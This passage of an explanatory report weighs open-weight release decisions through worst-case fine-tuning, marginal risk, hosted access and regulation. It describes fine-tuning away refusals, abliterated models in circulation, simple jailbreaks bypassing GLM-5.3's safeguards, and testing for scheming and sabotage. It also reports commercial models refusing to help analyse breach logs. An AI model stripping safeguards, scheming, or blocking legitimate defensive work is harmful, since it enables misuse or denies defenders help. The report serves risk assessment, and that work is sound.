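An invented example for an 8-billion-parameter model might read: "We tried full and LoRA fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples for up to 5,000 steps, with 40 settings and three seeds for each attack. The worst StrongREJECT score was 0.31, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, and it was still rising when we stopped. Before the attack, the defended model scored 43% on MMLU-Pro and 70% on GSM8K, compared with 45% and 74% for the undefended model. After the worst attack, it scored 41% and 66%. We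 did not test refusal ablation. An outside team that knew our method reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.52, and the model lost a similar amount of ability."

Readers of that claim should treat 0.52 as the worst known case for fine-tuning and assume that refusal ablation works until someone tests it.

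## Using the measurements in a release decision

A developer with a finished model can keep the weights private and sell access to the model's answers (inference access), let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, or publish the weights. At each step, users gain freedom and the developer loses ways to stop misuse. Which results matter also depends on the option the developer is considering.

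| Form of access | What a malicious user can do | Results that matter most | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference access | Try prompts | Attack success rate under prompt attacks, and how often monitoring catches misuse | Block requests, update the model, close accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train the model, within the service's limits | Share of harmful jobs that get past the provider's checks, and how harmful the resulting models are | The same, and delete fine-tuned models |
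| Open weights | Change anything, in private, for as long as they like | Dangerous ability once the refusals are gone, including after further training | Improve the next model |

Given the results of the tampering tests, a developer considering open weights should assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, and should test what the model can do without them. The release decision depends on the model's total danger without refusals rather than on the safety gap, and on whether people could already get the same help elsewhere.

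### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead used worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model before release to find the most dangerous ability an attacker could bring out. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

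The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it further in two fields. In biology, they wanted it to answer questions relevant to creating biological threats, find useful information online and spot mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, they wanted it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

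OpenAI's internal safety rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below that level.

| Compared with | Fine-tuned for biology | Fine-tuned for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the other three, and about equal on average in four outside tests | Lower on capture-the-flag challenges. Both scored 0% on simulated networks without hints |
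| Open-weight models | Strongest on average in the internal tests, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing in the outside tests | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding mistakes in procedures | No human scores |

A developer who tests only the released version of a model can miss abilities hidden by its refusals. On the long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the experts scored about 20%. After the biology training, the model beat the experts.

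Cybersecurity training had much less effect. The model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and its score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the score, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts might be acceptable to an attacker searching source code in private, but probably not to one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

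Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. That probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little biological risk. But some of the lead seems real. Even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than its open-weight rivals on a new test built from procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online.

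The comparison is weaker as an estimate of the worst an attacker could do. The researchers had fairly little training data in each field, used simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the pretraining data. They also note that most of the tests measure harmless skills that stand in for dangerous ones. The added risk in cybersecurity is unmeasured because there is no open-weight comparison in that field.

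SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the outside tests, and both it and the evaluation group METR gave feedback on the study. OpenAI made the final judgement itself. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after training with the company's best methods. The company also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025.

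### Thinking Machines' decision on Inkling

In 2026, Thinking Machines focused more narrowly on whether publishing the weights of Inkling and its smaller version would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, since neither was among the most capable models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

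The company's internal tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, direct requests for harmful content, misuse of a model that can operate software, and harmful prompts in 17 languages using text, images and audio. Thinking Machines found the results in line with those of other open-weight models. It then gave four outside organisations early access:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
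- Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tested for dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was under test.

According to the company's summary, in each area the testers either found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, or found Inkling's safeguards no weaker than those of its rivals. The second result would be reassuring for a chatbot that a company hosts itself, but much less so for downloadable weights, because an attacker can remove strong refusals as well as weak ones.

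For the more relevant test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and cyberattack tests on them. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk, and published the weights.

This evidence is thinner than OpenAI's. The company's account of the decision gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to its rivals or how uncertain the comparison was. It describes fine-tuning the models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An attacker with specialist data might therefore make Inkling more capable than it was in the tests. But the same attacker could instead train one of the stronger models already available to download, so the conclusion about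 added risk may well hold even if the study didn't bring out Inkling's full capability.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Both companies relied on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

The argument for judging releases this way is that if attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives users of the benefits of openness. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several of these benefits, including private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, and safety research that requires the weights.

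Critics object that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of dangerous ability, and that developers may publish anything up to 4 points better. If each new release uses the full allowance, the best score after *n* releases is

40 + 4*n*

Five releases raise the available ability by half, from 40% to 60%, even though every developer followed the rule and none added much. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A fixed ceiling would limit absolute risk because it doesn't change when a rival publishes a stronger model.

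The answer also depends on which existing models count. GLM-5.3, a 320-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how much this matters. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to write working attacks on known browser flaws, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

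A closed model belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use it for the harmful task. GLM-5.3 had no abilities beyond those of the best closed models, but anyone can download it, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increases what malicious users can do, though it also helps defenders.

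Timing affects the baseline too. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Defenders can use that period to repair systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards, so a release that brings forward an ability everyone expects still leaves them less time.

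Test scores also leave out price. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI estimated that Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. If two models score equally but one costs 45 times as much, the cheaper one is more useful to an attacker who wants to run thousands of attempts.

Another objection is that developers design and judge their own tests. OpenAI chose the High threshold, the tests and the rival models used for comparison, and its own advisory group judged gpt-oss. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not decided what evidence should justify wider access or what should stop a release. Commercial interest also affects the warnings, since Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models. Government testers have less commercial interest in the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation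 published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and also found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That supports Anthropic's account of the model's ability, but not necessarily its view of the harm that will follow.

### Hosted access and staged release

A developer that won't publish a model's weights can still offer fine-tuning on its own servers. Stanford HAI argued in a 2024 brief that this makes a closed model almost as risky as an open one. Later jailbreak-tuning attacks on commercial services support the argument.

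Thinking Machines agrees that hosted fine-tuning makes greater misuse possible than inference access does, but says the risk is still lower than with open weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access.

How much monitoring helps depends on how long an attacker needs the model. If the provider notices each harmful request with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* requests all go unnoticed is

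(1 − *m*)^*k*

If *m* is 5%, someone who needs one answer has a 95% chance of getting it unnoticed, while someone whose project takes 100 harmful requests has only a 0.6% chance of making them all unnoticed. Real attackers can improve these odds by opening new accounts and disguising their requests, but the long project should still be riskier for them. Stanford HAI's argument is therefore strongest for harm that takes a few good answers, and Thinking Machines' reply is strongest for long projects, such as a cyberattack in which the model works for days. For downloaded weights, *m* is zero because they run on private machines.

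The reply also requires the provider to be the only source of the original model, which is not the case for Inkling.

Hosted access can be one stage on the way to open weights. Under Thinking Machines' proposal, a developer might first give defenders inference access so they can find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Each of these stages gives the developer evidence about misuse while the model can still be withdrawn. Thinking Machines does not think every model's weights should be released.

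Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, but published the weights after only two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By contrast, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before its September assessment of GLM-5.3, and in that time Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but hardly enough to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit. A staged release needs a condition for moving to the next stage, such as a set share of the reported vulnerabilities being fixed, as well as a date.

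### Modified models in circulation

People do remove safeguards and share the results. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, the popular name for models after refusal ablation. That is a roughly tenfold rise from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in November by the newsletter Transformer, counted more than 6,500 in July. His count also included models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the two figures for 2026 don't show how fast the number grew between May and July.

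These are counts of uploads, and one original model can account for many of them. They don't show how many people use the models or for what. Stokel-Walker quotes the developer of one removal tool, who says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face forbids models designed for gaining unauthorised access or writing malicious code, but it is unclear whether this rule covers a model that has only had its refusals removed. In October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive cyber operations, but other models with similar descriptions remained in November.

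The Combating Terrorism Center describes a pilot test of terrorism-related requests in which open-weight models modified to remove refusals ("abliterated" models) had almost no guardrails left. People who use these models don't need the knowledge or computing power to remove refusals themselves, which is a further reason for a developer to treat the version of its model without refusals as part of the release.

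Evidence of serious harm is scarcer. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but only weak evidence that misuse is rare, because a month is short and investigators will often be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

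Open weights also have at least one documented benefit to defenders. After an attacker using an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used the open-weight GLM-5.2, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported. A release decision should take such uses into account, although a developer could also meet this need by giving vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer refusals.

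### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US federal policy leaves the decision largely to developers. The White House's June 2, 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a classified process to test models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and section 3 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

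The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, and its testing process covers only cyber abilities, not biology. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework for carrying out the order would exempt open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). If the reported exemption is real, it covers the releases that nobody can reverse. The journalists noted on August 5 that open models did not yet match the best US ones, but within about two weeks GLM-5.3's cyber scores made that much less certain.

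The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models, with lighter duties for many open ones. Article 53 exempts some providers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, a provider must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers of those models must carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

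People who modify a model can become providers themselves. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Qi and colleagues' attack on the TAR defence, on a much smaller model, used less than a millionth of that. Someone who removes a model's refusals will therefore almost never take on a provider's duties under this test, although other laws may still apply to what they do with the result.

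### An invented decision

Suppose, in an invented example, that a developer is deciding how to release a new model, and biology is the main concern. The developer removes the model's refusals, trains it further on biology and tests it on 800 questions with expert-written answers. Specialists typically answer 60% correctly. The best downloadable model, with the same fine-tuning and tools, scores 38%.

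Before seeing any results, the developer agrees with outside biosecurity experts on three conditions for publishing the weights:

- The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the worst-case score must be below 50%, whatever other models can do.
- The upper end of the interval for the model's lead over the best downloadable model must be below 5 percentage points.
- Doubling the length of the fine-tuning must raise the score by less than 2 points.

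The table shows three possible sets of results.

| Worst-case score (95% interval) | Lead over the best downloadable model (95% interval) | Gain from doubling the fine-tuning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (33% to 39%) | −2 points (−7 to +3) | 1 point | Open weights |
| 57% (54% to 60%) | +19 points (+14 to +24) | 1 point | Hosted access |
| 44% (41% to 47%) | +6 points (+1 to +11) | 4 points | More tests |

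A score of 36% meets all three conditions. The developer can publish the weights even if the original model's refusals were easy to remove, because the score already reflects their removal. The developer should still run the same kind of test in cybersecurity, since a result in biology isn't evidence about hacking.

At 57%, the stripped model is close to specialist level and far ahead of anything people can download. The developer should keep the weights private and start with monitored inference access. Before adding a fine-tuning service, it should have an outside team attack that service under realistic limits on data and settings. If the team can produce a model that scores 57%, get it through the checks and use it undetected, the developer should continue to offer only inference access.

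The 44% result is unclear. The score is below the ceiling, but it was still rising when training stopped, and the lead could be as small as 1 point or as large as 11. More questions would narrow the interval for the lead. Comparing the models question by question may also narrow it without further testing, because both answer the same questions. The developer should also lengthen the fine-tuning until the score levels off, repeat it with other seeds, and have specialists grade some written plans. Because published weights cannot be taken back, the developer can offer inference access in the meantime and publish the weights later if the results are good.

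Suppose the developer gets the 57% result, and a month later a rival publishes a model that also scores 57%. The developer's model no longer has a lead, but it is still above the 50% ceiling. Someone who cares only about marginal risk would now publish it. The developer has reason to wait, because a second model could be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, and because a ceiling that rises whenever a rival crosses it would no longer limit what gets released. A better reason to raise the ceiling would be evidence that defences had improved, such as tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders, or that high test scores do not translate into practical help for novices.
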